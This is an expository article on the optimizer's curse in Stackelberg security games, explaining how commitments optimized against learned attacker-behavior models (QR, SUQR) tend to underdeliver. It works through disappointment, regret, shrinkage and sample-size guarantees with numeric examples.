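# The optimizer's curse in commitments tuned against learned models of behavior

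## Committing first against a learned model of the follower

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes that commitment before choosing what to do. Patrol schedules, audit rules and reward schemes are all commitments of this kind. The best-known applications are Stackelberg security games, in which a defender spreads a few guards over many targets and an attacker then picks a target. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport adopted a program based on such a game to randomize the checkpoints on its access roads. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists later applications, including the scheduling of US federal air marshals, Coast Guard patrols in American ports and anti-poaching patrols in Uganda and Malaysia.

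A leader can choose well only if it can predict how the follower will respond. Early systems assumed an attacker who never errs. Later ones often use a behavior model, a predictor fitted to records of how followers have responded. A computer then searches for the commitment with the highest value under that model. This search tends to select commitments whose value the model overestimates. This is a case of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate.

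### Three targets and one guard

A defender has one guard for three buildings, A, B and C, and an attacker will break into one of them. If the guard stood at A every day, an attacker who had watched for a week would go to B or C, so the defender randomizes. Its commitment is a list of probabilities, one for each building, that add up to one because there is one guard. With (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the guard is at A on 60% of days, at B on 30% and at C on 10%. Researchers call these probabilities the coverage. An attacker who watches for long enough can learn the coverage, but not where the guard will be on a given day.

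The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The defender loses nothing if the guard happens to be at the building under attack.

| Building | Attacker's reward, no guard there | Attacker's penalty, guard there | Defender's payoff, no guard there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | −10 |
| B | 5 | −2 | −4 |
| C | 3 | −2 | −6 |

The two sides can rank the buildings differently. Here C is worth least to the attacker, but the defender would rather lose B than C.

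The defender's expected value is a sum over targets, the probability of an attack on each multiplied by what an attack there costs on average:

V(x) = Σᵢ qᵢ(x) · [xᵢGᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)Lᵢ]

In this formula, xᵢ is the coverage of target i, Gᵢ is the defender's payoff if the guard is there and Lᵢ is its payoff if not. The term qᵢ(x) is the probability that the attacker picks target i after seeing the whole coverage x. Under (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the defender loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average from an attack on A, 2.8 from an attack on B and 5.4 from an attack on C. The defender knows all of this before anyone attacks, except q.

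### What the attacker does with the coverage

The oldest assumption is that the attacker is perfectly rational. The attacker works out the expected value of each target, Uᵢ = xᵢPᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the reward and Pᵢ the penalty, and attacks the target where it is highest. In the example, the three values are 2.0, 2.9 and 2.5, so the attacker breaks into B with certainty and the defender's expected payoff is −2.80.

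When several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, the usual assumption is that the attacker chooses the one best for the defender. This assumption matters because optimizing the coverage tends to create such ties. Sinha, Fang and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards in which the optimal coverage leaves every target worth exactly zero to the attacker. The defender's value is −0.5 if ties are broken in its favor, but about −2.1 if the attacker picks among the four targets at random. The standard defense of the assumption is that the defender can shift its coverage slightly to make the favorable target strictly best for the attacker, but this works only if the attacker notices so small a difference.

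People mostly do not. Quantal response (QR) is a model in which the follower chooses better options more often, but not always:

qᵢ(x) = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

The parameter λ measures the attacker's rationality. In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) explain that the attacker chooses at random when λ = 0 and approaches perfect rationality as λ grows without limit. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) say that studies with human subjects typically find values between 0.5 and 2. These values are meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, λ must be divided by ten to describe the same behavior.

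QR still supposes that people compute expected values, if noisily. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, dropped that supposition. In their subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), a weighted sum of the numbers on the attacker's screen takes the place of expected value:

qᵢ(x) = exp(w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵢ + w₃Pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w₁xⱼ + w₂Rⱼ + w₃Pⱼ)

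Adding a probability to a reward is odd as arithmetic, and they concede that it looks unconventional. Their suggested explanation is that people may decide by simple rules of thumb. The weights that they fitted to play in an online game with eight targets and three guards were −9.85 on coverage, 0.37 on reward and 0.15 on penalty. For QR they used λ = 0.76, an estimate from earlier experiments. With these numbers, the coverage (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) draws the following responses:

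| Follower | Attacks A | Attacks B | Attacks C | Defender's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 0% | 100% | 0% | −2.80 |
| QR | 22.5% | 44.6% | 32.9% | −3.93 |
| SUQR | 3.5% | 21.8% | 74.7% | −4.78 |

The same commitment therefore has three values, depending on which attacker it faces. The last two rows differ because guards deter the two attackers differently. Under QR, coverage deters an attacker in proportion to what is at stake, so ten extra percentage points cut the odds of an attack on A by about 53%, but cut the odds on C, where there is less to win, by only 32%. Under SUQR, the same ten points cut the odds by 63% at any building. The SUQR attacker therefore avoids the heavily guarded A and more often attacks C, which the defender has left almost unguarded.

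### Fitting first, optimizing afterwards

The leader has to estimate the formulas' parameters from data. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard method, the two-stage approach. It starts from records of past coverage, the features of the targets, and the attacks that followed. In a wildlife park, the features might be animal counts and the distance to the park's edge.

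In the first stage, an analyst picks a family of models, such as SUQR, and looks for the weights that make the recorded attacks most probable. If Nᵢ attacks fell on target i under a given coverage, the analyst maximizes Σᵢ Nᵢ log qᵢ, summed over all the recorded coverages. For SUQR this function has a single peak, so a computer finds the best fit easily. Nguyen and colleagues estimated their three weights from 33 people and ten games.

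In the second stage, the fitted response replaces the true q in the defender's formula, and the computer searches for the coverage with the highest V. This search is harder because V can have several peaks, so Yang and colleagues ran a local search from many random starting points. The search treats the fitted response as the truth, even where little or no data support it.

The first stage trains the model for accuracy, but a more accurate model can give the defender worse coverage. Perrault and colleagues illustrate this with a rational attacker, one guard and three targets that the defender values equally. The attacker values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the best coverage is (0.5, 0.5, 0). An analyst who estimated the values at 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would be badly wrong about the third target but still choose the best coverage. Another analyst's estimates of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 would be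 closer to the truth on every target, yet they would lead the defender to move about a quarter of the guard's time to the third target, where it is wasted. Perrault and colleagues propose training the model to produce good decisions instead, an approach called decision-focused learning.

### The data a leader does not have

Poaching supplies far more cases than attacks on airports and ports, which are rare. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) gives this as a reason why learned behavior models took hold in wildlife protection. Even so, poaching records are poor. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) used a year of data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, with 655 recorded attacks over 2,423 cells of one square kilometer each. The rangers could not be everywhere, so they missed attacks, and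 their animal counts were incomplete. Nobody had recorded the coverage probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from the patrol records.

More patrolling would fix some of this, but it would not by itself show how followers respond to coverages that nobody has tried, which is the information an optimizer needs most. De Nittis and Trovò describe an attack surface, the space of all combinations of coverage and target features, of which followers have faced only a part. A behavior model interpolates between observations on that part, but elsewhere its predictions follow from the formula the analyst happened to choose.

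Sinha, Kar and Tambe consider the extreme case, a defender who has only ever used one coverage. A model can then predict attacks very accurately, because it is tested only on more attacks under that same coverage, and still be useless for choosing another. In the version of SUQR that they analyze, each target has its own constant for attractiveness, so that qᵢ is proportional to exp(w₁xᵢ + cᵢ). If x never varies, any value of w₁ fits the data equally well, since the constants can absorb the difference. The data show how often people attack each target under the current coverage, but not how that would change if the guard moved. Sinha, Kar and Tambe offered this as an explanation for why behavior models with good predictive accuracy had yielded defender strategies that performed poorly, a puzzle they credit to Ford, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) in *Beware the Soothsayer*.

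### Predicted value, realized value and regret

Suppose the defender in the three-building example assumes that the attacker follows QR with λ = 0.76, but the attacker actually follows SUQR. To keep the arithmetic short, the defender chooses among only three coverages. The predicted value of each coverage is V computed with the fitted QR response, and the realized value is V computed with the attacker's actual response.

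| Coverage of A, B, C | Predicted value | Realized value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −3.93 | −4.78 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −4.11 | −4.09 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | −4.95 | −4.45 |

The defender picks the first row, which has the best predicted value but the worst realized value of the three. The commitment delivers nearly 0.9 less than predicted; the average of this shortfall over the datasets the leader might have collected is the expected disappointment. The regret is the value of the best available commitment minus the realized value of the chosen one, here −4.09 − (−4.78) = 0.69. The behavior model underestimated the value of the third coverage and predicted the second almost exactly, but neither error appeared in the defender's results because the defender deployed only the first. The payoffs were chosen to illustrate this effect, and with others the same mistaken belief could leave the defender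 better off than predicted.

Regret can also occur without disappointment. In Perrault and colleagues' game, the analyst who estimated 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 would choose a coverage of roughly (0.37, 0.37, 0.26) and predict a loss of 0.63 per attack. The real attacker would inflict exactly that loss, so the defender would never learn that a loss of 0.5 had been achievable. A leader who keeps good records can at least estimate the realized value of the commitments it deployed. It cannot estimate regret from those records alone, because regret also depends on the value of commitments it did not deploy.

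Rahman and colleagues measured the first sort of gap, which they describe as between booked and realized value, in a simulated network of 16 computers where the defender places decoys. They took the commitment that is optimal against a perfectly rational attacker and tested it against attackers who follow QR. With one standard scoring of the machines' vulnerabilities, the booked value was −76.9 and the realized value about −77.4. With an older version of the same scoring, the booked value was −63.1 and the realized value roughly −80. Favorable tie-breaking accounts for the gap. The optimization left several machines equally attractive to the attacker, and the booked value counted only the one that suited the defender best. Shifting the coverage slightly to break the ties does not help against a noisy attacker, who responds only to differences on the order of 1/λ.

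However, a formula produced both the booked and the "realized" figures in that study, with no human attackers. A second model, often closely related to the first, also plays the follower in the right-hand column of the table above and in much of the published evidence on learned commitments. Such an evaluation can expose an error that the researchers thought to build in, but it will miss one that both models share. Readers therefore need to know whether people or a model supplied the responses behind any reported value of an optimized commitment. The central question for the whole subject is how far a leader can trust a commitment's predicted value when it chose the commitment because that value was the highest.

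## Theory: why the chosen commitment is worth less than predicted

The optimizer's curse arises even if the leader's predictions have no built-in optimism. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved this for decisions in general and named the effect. They were writing about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several options, such as different ways to develop an oil field, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The same argument applies to commitments whose values are estimated with a behavior model. Statisticians often call the effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize's value.

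### The highest of several estimates

Suppose a leader can choose among n commitments. The true value of commitment i, μᵢ, is its average result against the real follower, and Vᵢ is the leader's estimate of μᵢ. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that if the leader could collect its data many times, the estimates for each commitment would average out to its true value. The leader picks commitment k, which has the highest estimate. The commitment with the highest true value is m, which may also be k.

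Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof in two steps. The estimate of k is at least as high as the estimate of m, because otherwise the leader would have picked m. The true value of k is at most the true value of m, because m is the best. Together these give

Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ

The right-hand side is the estimation error for a single commitment that does not depend on the data. This error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the average disappointment, on the left-hand side, cannot be negative. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, the average disappointment is zero only if the leader is certain to pick the best option, and positive otherwise.

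The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler take three options that are all truly worth zero, with estimates whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With 30 options it is about two, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

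Options of equal value are in a sense the worst case, since even a perfect analysis could not tell them apart. If the true values are instead −Δ, 0 and Δ, the leader picks the best option more often and the disappointment shrinks. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction, traced the published figures to an error in their simulation and replaced them:

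| Separation Δ, in standard deviations | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a separation of one standard deviation, the paper printed 0.22 instead of the correct value, 0.54. At that separation, a leader chooses correctly almost three times in four but still overestimates what it will get by about half a standard deviation.

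### Five attacks at two sites

A small guarding problem shows the same effect with counts. A leader has one guard and two sites, and attackers strike both sites equally often, whatever the guard does. Not knowing this, the leader records five attacks, posts the guard permanently at the site that suffered more of them, and predicts that the guard will intercept the same share of future attacks as that site suffered among the five.

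| Split of the five attacks | How often it occurs | Predicted interception | Realized interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 62.5% | 60% | 50% |
| 4–1 | 31.25% | 80% | 50% |
| 5–0 | 6.25% | 100% | 50% |

The predictions average 69%, but the guard intercepts 50% of attacks. Each site's record is unbiased on its own, because over many repetitions each site suffers half of the recorded attacks. The predictions are too high because the leader looks at both records and keeps the higher one.

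The regret here is zero, because the other site would have been no better. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, makes the general point that the optimizer's decisions need not be bad, but that a naive estimate of their results is too high. A leader that only had to choose a site would lose nothing, but one that used the 69% to justify the cost of the guard might regret hiring him.

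Now suppose that 60% of attacks fall on one site and 40% on the other. Five attacks point to the right site about 68% of the time. The predictions average 70%, the guard intercepts 54%, and a leader who knew the true split would have achieved 60%. This time there is both disappointment and regret, and an identity in Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on choosing the best arm of a randomized experiment, connects the two:

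Vₖ − μₖ = (Vₖ − μₘ) + (μₘ − μₖ)

The left-hand side is the disappointment. The first bracket is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the value of the truly best option, and the second is the regret. In the example, the average disappointment of 16.6 percentage points consists of 10.2 points from the first bracket and 6.4 points of regret. With unbiased estimates, the first bracket is never negative on average, so expected disappointment is at least as large as expected regret. A leader could therefore use its average shortfall over many decisions as a rough ceiling on its average regret. This ceiling can fail if the estimates are biased. In the previous section's example, the analyst who misjudged the attacker's preferences had regret but no disappointment.

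More data would reduce the overestimate, but slowly. If the two equal sites had suffered 50 recorded attacks instead of five, the predictions would average 55.6%, and the overestimate would be a little under a third as large. A leader could also choose the site using one batch of attacks and predict interception from another. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that this removes the average disappointment, since the second batch played no part in the choice. However, the leader would then have fewer attacks to base the choice on.

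### A model that overrates deterrence

In both of those examples, the leader estimated each option separately. With a behavior model, a few fitted weights determine the predicted value of every commitment, so an error in one weight makes all the predictions wrong.

Take a defender with one guard for two sites, A and B. The guard covers A with probability x and B with probability 1 − x. A successful attack costs the defender 10 at A and 4 at B. If q is the probability that the attacker chooses A, then the attacker's behavior follows

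log(q / (1 − q)) = w · (x − (1 − x)) + 1

The 1 means that, under equal coverage, the attacker prefers A and chooses it 73% of the time. The weight w measures how strongly guards deter. Its true value is −4, but the defender's model has learned −8, so it doubles the effect of coverage. The expected loss is

L(x) = 10(1 − x)q + 4x(1 − q)

| Coverage of A | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
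| 0.50 | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| 0.60 | 2.97 | 3.28 |
| 0.66 | 2.77 | 2.97 |
| 0.73 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| 0.80 | 3.17 | 2.96 |

Searching in steps of one percentage point, the defender chooses to cover A with probability 0.66. It predicts a loss of 2.77 but suffers 2.97. Covering A with probability 0.73 would have reduced the loss to 2.85. The model predicts that 17% of attacks will fall on A, but 43% do.

The search ends up where the model is too optimistic because of how the costs vary with coverage. An attack on A costs 10(1 − x) on average and an attack on B costs 4x, so the two are equal at x = 5/7, or about 0.71. Below that coverage, attacks on A cost more, so a model that sends too many attackers to B makes the coverage look better than it is. Above it, attacks on B cost more, and the same mistake makes the coverage look worse. The search compares the two sides and settles on the one that looks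 better than it is. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes this danger for policies learned from data, where the optimization can "systematically exploit its prediction errors" even if the model fits its training data very well. A defender who had only ever used equal coverage would have no warning of the model's mistake.

At 5/7 coverage, the defender loses about 2.86 wherever the attacker goes. The defender could have found this coverage without any behavior model and lost less than it did with the wrong one. Even a perfect model would have reduced this loss by less than 0.01, so the defender took a real risk for almost no gain. The gain is this small because of the particular numbers in this example, and in other games knowing the attacker's behavior is worth much more.

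The search in this example exploits an error, but this is not yet the optimizer's curse in Smith and Winkler's sense, because the model has one fixed error and their result is an average over all the estimates that the leader's data might have produced. Another sample of attacks might have led the defender to underrate deterrence. If it had learned a weight of −2, for example, it would cover A with probability 0.84, predict a loss of 2.64 and suffer 3.09. If −8 and −2 were equally likely, the predicted loss would average 2.70 and the actual loss 3.03. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel, because the search moves to the other side of 5/7 when the error changes sign.

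The theorem does not guarantee this result, because it assumes that the estimated value of each commitment is unbiased. Unbiased estimates of w do not ensure that, since the attack probabilities are not linear in w. In this example, the result follows from the losses instead. Any model, however wrong, predicts a loss of 2.86 at a coverage of 5/7, so the lowest loss it predicts cannot be above 2.86. The lowest loss the defender can actually achieve is 2.85. The actual loss can therefore be much higher than predicted, but at most about 0.01 lower. In games where the best commitment is worth far more than the safest one, a wrong model could also be too pessimistic about the commitment it selects.

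### What makes the shortfall larger

Noise in the estimates has the most direct effect. When the options have equal true values, as in Smith and Winkler's first example, doubling the standard deviation of the errors doubles the expected disappointment. If some estimates are noisier than others, the choice also favors the noisy ones. For example, suppose two patrol schedules are equally valuable, but one has been used for years and its value is known precisely, while the other is untried and its estimate has a standard error of one. The untried schedule will have the higher estimate half of the time, and the leader will then overestimate its value by 0.8 on average. Choosing the familiar schedule brings no disappointment. Since a behavior model usually has the least data about commitments that nobody has used, a search for the highest value is likely to favor them.

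The number of candidates matters too, but the figures for ten or 30 options assume independent errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of this assumption with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the leader picks an overestimated option whenever there is one, so the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half of the time and too low otherwise, so the average disappointment is zero. If they always disagree, one estimate is always too high and the leader picks that option, so the disappointment is always the full amount.

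Predictions made with the same behavior model share many errors across commitments, and some of these don't affect the choice. For example, a model that overestimates the total number of attacks by a tenth exaggerates the losses under every schedule in the same proportion, so the same schedule still looks best. An error in the deterrence weight from the last example can affect the choice, because it raises the predicted value on one side of 5/7 and lowers it on the other. The errors at 0.66 and 0.84 therefore always have opposite signs. The earlier example with two sites had the same problem, since every attack recorded at one site was an attack not recorded at the other.

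A computer searching over coverages compares far more than 30 candidates, but this does not make the disappointment enormous, because many of the candidates are nearly identical. The model's error is almost the same at coverages of 0.66 and 0.67, so adding the second to the list changes little. The number of different ways the model can be wrong probably matters more than the number of coverages the computer tries. A model with one uncertain weight can be wrong in few ways, while a model with a separate constant for every target in a large park can be wrong about each of them, which gives the search many more chances to find a coverage whose value the model overestimates. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023), a paper on decisions optimized directly against data, notes that the curse is related to overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to fit the noise in its training data.

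### Shrinking the estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, a distribution describing what the options are likely to be worth before the analysis. The leader then ranks the options by their posterior means, the average true value given both the prior and the estimates. If the prior is normal with mean m₀ and variance τ², and the estimate Vᵢ has normal error with variance sᵢ², the posterior mean is

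αᵢVᵢ + (1 − αᵢ)m₀, where αᵢ = τ² / (τ² + sᵢ²)

Shrinkage moves the estimate toward the prior mean, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is. Statisticians usually treat shrinkage as a way to reduce variance by accepting some bias. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, stress that after selection, shrinkage is needed to reduce the bias itself.

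If the prior is right, the remedy removes the expected disappointment completely. An option's posterior mean is by definition its average true value, given the estimates. The leader's choice depends only on those estimates, so the true value of whichever option it picks will, on average, equal that option's posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that choosing by posterior means also gives a true value at least as high, on average, as choosing by the raw estimates.

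Shrinkage changes the choice mainly when the estimates differ in precision. Suppose schedules in a district are worth −4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An untried schedule has an estimate of −3.0 and a standard error of 1, while a better-known one has an estimate of −3.2 and a standard error of 0.5. The formula shrinks the first to −3.5 and the second only to −3.36, so the leader should prefer the second. If the standard errors were equal, both estimates would move toward −4 in the same proportion and keep their order, so the leader would make the same choice but with a lower prediction. Berman and colleagues similarly found that, in simulated experiments with two arms of equal size, picking the arm with the higher raw average did best on regret, although other methods often gave better estimates of the winner's value.

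Shrinkage can leave much of the disappointment in place if the prior is wrong. In the example of five attacks at two sites, suppose the leader believes that every possible split between the sites is equally likely. Its posterior mean for a site with k of the five attacks is (k + 1)/7, so it predicts 57%, 71% or 86% interception where the raw frequencies are 60%, 80% or 100%. If the leader faced many pairs of sites and the splits did vary this way, it would predict 71% on average and intercept 71%. But if attackers always strike both sites equally, the same leader predicts 63% on average and intercepts 50%. Shrinkage then removes only about a third of the disappointment, because the prior treats lopsided splits as common.

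Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, shows that the size of the correction can depend heavily on how the options are related. In his example, the most active of several drugs in a screening experiment has an observed mean of 3, while the others average 1. If the drugs' true activities are independent draws from a known population, his formula shrinks the 3 to 2, regardless of the number of drugs. If the drugs belong to a family with similar activities, the result depends on how many there are and how similar they are. With 100 drugs, it can be anywhere from about 1 to a little above 2. A leader's possible commitments are surely more like a family of drugs than like independent draws, since neighboring coverages have similar values, but it is hard to estimate how similar they are from the data for a single decision.

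Some evidence on shrinkage comes from real outcomes instead of another model's predictions, though the outcomes are from software experiments, not games against a follower. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) studies experiments at Meta, which often launches a product change because its test result looked good. In 10,000 simulated experiments with a correct prior, shrunken estimates were unbiased even among the selected winners. When very large effects were much more common than the prior allowed, however, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction because it pulled down the genuine successes. The paper also examines 167 actual experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Without correction, the average gap between the first estimate and the repeated result was 0.00128. Ordinary shrinkage reduced it to 0.00112, and the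 paper's own version, which shrinks extreme results less, reduced it by about a fifth, to 0.00101.

A park service with only one patrol schedule in its records cannot estimate its prior from past results, as a company that has run hundreds of comparable experiments can. The noise term sᵢ² is also hard for it to estimate, because the term should cover everything that could make the prediction wrong, and the standard errors of a fitted behavior model cover only the randomness of the sample. If the follower does not behave according to the model's formula, more data will drive those standard errors toward zero and remove the shrinkage, but the predictions will still be wrong. Such errors can persist even with unlimited data or sample splitting, and *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that the usual justifications for model-based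 evaluation do not rule them out.

### A limit on regret

A leader that has no credible prior can still limit its regret if it knows how wrong its predictions could be. Suppose that the predicted value of every available commitment is within e of its true value. Then

μₖ ≥ Vₖ − e ≥ Vₘ − e ≥ μₘ − 2e

The chosen commitment k is worth at least its prediction minus e. That prediction is at least as high as the prediction for the best commitment m, which is at least m's true value minus e. So the regret is at most 2e, and the disappointment is at most e. The argument doesn't use averages or assume that the errors are random, so it also covers a fixed error like the wrong deterrence weight.

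The factor of two is unavoidable. If two commitments are truly worth −4 and −2, and the model's estimate of each is off by 1, both estimates may be −3. The leader may then choose the worse commitment and lose 2, which is 2e. Usually the loss is much smaller. In the deterrence example, the largest error at any coverage is about 0.34, which limits the regret to about 0.69, but the actual regret is 0.11. The largest error occurs when the guard covers A only 36% of the time. The loss there is more than 5 both in the model and in reality, so the error doesn't affect the choice.

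The condition is demanding because it applies to every commitment the leader might choose, including coverages that no attacker has ever faced. A single large error among those can mislead the search. The leader could limit the search to commitments near those already tried, where a small e is easier to justify, but it might then miss a better one elsewhere. Sample-size guarantees are meant to establish a small e over all the commitments by specifying how many responses the leader must observe and under which coverages.

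## Theory: what accuracy guarantees cover, and followers who mislead the learner

To use the limit on regret from the previous section, a leader needs a model that is accurate for every coverage it might choose. Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, showed that a defender can learn such a model by observing responses to only three coverages. The result depends on their assumptions about the attacker, who chooses target i with probability

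qᵢ(x) = exp(uᵢ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ(xⱼ))

The function uᵢ describes how attractive target i is at each level of coverage. In the simplest case it is linear, uᵢ = wᵢxᵢ + cᵢ, with a separate slope and constant for each target. SUQR is the special case in which all the slopes are equal. The attacker must also respond the same way every time, without learning from earlier successes and failures.

### Three coverages are enough if the formula is right

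Adding the same number to every target's attractiveness leaves the attack probabilities unchanged, so the defender can set the constant of one target, n, to zero. The attack frequencies under any one coverage then give an equation for each of the other targets:

log(qᵢ / qₙ) = wᵢxᵢ + cᵢ − wₙxₙ

This equation has three unknowns, wᵢ, cᵢ and wₙ, so the defender needs three coverages to solve it. De Nittis and Trovò, who restate the theorem in their survey, give two requirements for these coverages. Every target's coverage must differ between any two of them, by at least some amount ν. And if the defender plots target i's coverage against target n's, the three points must form a triangle instead of lying on a line. If a is twice the area of the smallest such triangle, the number of attacks needed under each coverage grows in proportion to

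(1/ρ) · (1/(ενa))² · log(n/δ)

Here ε is the largest error the defender will accept in any target's attractiveness, ρ is the smallest attack probability, n is the number of targets, and δ is the chance of failure. Halving either ν or a quadruples the number of attacks.

The three coverages compared in the first section, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), fail both requirements. They only move coverage from A to C and leave B at 0.3, so even unlimited data would not show how attackers react to more or less guarding at B. Rotating the first coverage across the three targets, as in (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), gives ν = 0.2 and a = 0.19.

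The formula omits a constant, so a defender can't use it to work out how many attacks to wait for. For a rough estimate, suppose there are 40 attacks under one coverage, and one target draws about 10% of them (4 attacks) and another about 30% (12 attacks). The standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is about √(1/4 + 1/12), or 0.58. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,300 attacks under that coverage alone.

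An error in attractiveness then becomes an error in the defender's value. If each uᵢ is off by at most ε, every predicted attack probability is within a factor of exp(2ε) of the true one, which for ε up to 1/4 means a relative error of at most 4ε. If the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the predicted value of any coverage is therefore within 4ε of its true value, and the regret from optimizing is at most twice that, 8ε. In the three-building example, where payoffs range from −10 to 0, the regret bound is 40ε. An error of 0.1 could then reduce the defender's payoff by up to 4, nearly as much as its total loss under the coverages considered there. This is a worst case, but the guarantee is informative only when the defender has learned the attacker's preferences very precisely.

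The requirement of three coverages also assumes that attractiveness is linear in coverage. If attractiveness is a polynomial of degree d, the defender needs 2d + 1 coverages. If it can be any function that changes by at most L per unit of coverage, the proof approximates it with a polynomial of degree 12L/ε. The SUQR weights that Nguyen and colleagues fitted imply an L of about 10, so with ε = 0.1 the theorem would require 2,401 different coverages.

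A defender who wrongly assumes that a target's attractiveness falls linearly with coverage may see no sign of the error in the data. Suppose attackers ignore guards at a target until its coverage reaches 30%, and each further ten points reduce its attractiveness by 1. If the defender has tried coverages of 40%, 50% and 60%, a straight line will fit the results perfectly. But at 10% coverage, that line overestimates the target's attractiveness by 2, which means it overestimates the odds of an attack there by a factor of about seven.

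### Accuracy on average

Haghtalab and colleagues let the defender choose which coverages to try. Sinha and colleagues, in the study that used a year of poaching data from Uganda, analyzed a defender who has to work with whatever records exist. They treat the recorded coverages as random draws from some distribution and ask how many attacks it takes to fit a model that is, with probability 1 − δ, nearly as accurate as the best in its family. "Nearly" means within α on the average log score, a standard measure of how well predicted probabilities match events. For a game with T targets, the required number is, up to a constant:

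| Family of models | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| SUQR with weights common to all targets | (1/α²) · (log(1/δ) + log(T/α)) |
| SUQR with a separate constant for each target | (1/α²) · (log(1/δ) + T log(T/α)) |
| Any response that changes smoothly with coverage | (1/α²) · (log(1/δ) + Tᵀ⁺¹/αᵀ) |

With ten targets and α = 0.1, the last term in each row is about 5, 46 and 10²¹. The most flexible family still predicted attacks best on the Ugandan data, although these values suggest that it should do very badly in a park with thousands of cells. In 99 of 100 random splits of the data, its error on the log scale stayed below 2.15, compared with 2.47 for SUQR with separate constants and 2.9 for ordinary SUQR. The flexible family did worse than SUQR on a laboratory data set with 16 coverages and about 40 attacks on each, where Sinha and colleagues fitted the models to 11 coverages and tested them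 on the other five. They suggest that the flexible family had too little data, and that poachers may behave in more complicated ways than online volunteers. The laboratory test is more relevant to a defender who wants to change its coverage, because the models had to predict responses to coverages outside the fitting data. Both tests measured only predictions, so they do not show how well a coverage optimized against any of these models would have performed.

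The guarantee also concerns average accuracy over the coverages in the data, so it does not rule out the failure that Sinha and colleagues illustrated with a defender who had only ever used one coverage. They then work out what else the defender needs. Real and predicted responses must both change smoothly with coverage, and the records must include enough coverages close to the best one and enough close to the one that the defender ends up choosing. "Enough" means a share of the records greater than

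Δ = (α + ε*)^(1/3)

where ε* measures how far the best model in the family is from the attacker's real behavior.

The argument runs as follows. A low average error implies that the model is accurate for all but a share Δ of the recorded coverages. If more than that share lie near the best coverage, the model must be accurate for at least one of them, and smoothness extends this accuracy to the best coverage itself. The same holds for the chosen coverage. With small errors at both, the chosen coverage can fall short of the best by at most

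2√2 · Δ + (K + 1 + 6K̂) · r

where r is the distance that counts as "close", and K and K̂ limit how quickly the real and predicted responses can change. Sinha and colleagues print this as a bound on the predicted value of the chosen coverage. However, the requirement of data near that coverage suggests that they mean its realized value.

These conditions are hard to meet. Even if α + ε* were only 0.001, Δ would be 0.1 and the first term 0.28, in a game where no payoff exceeds 1. The errors measured in Uganda were all above 1, so Δ exceeds 1 and the guarantee is empty. If K̂ is about 10, as the SUQR weights from the online game imply, keeping its contribution below 0.1 requires recorded coverages that differ from the best one by no more than about 0.2 percentage points in total across all targets. More data reduce α but not ε*, so a defender using the wrong family of models cannot make Δ arbitrarily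 small.

Sinha and colleagues recommend collecting data on attacks under many different coverages rather than many attacks under a few. Haghtalab and colleagues need only three coverages because they assume that a known formula connects the responses under those three to the responses under all others. A defender who doubts the formula needs data near the coverages it is seriously considering.

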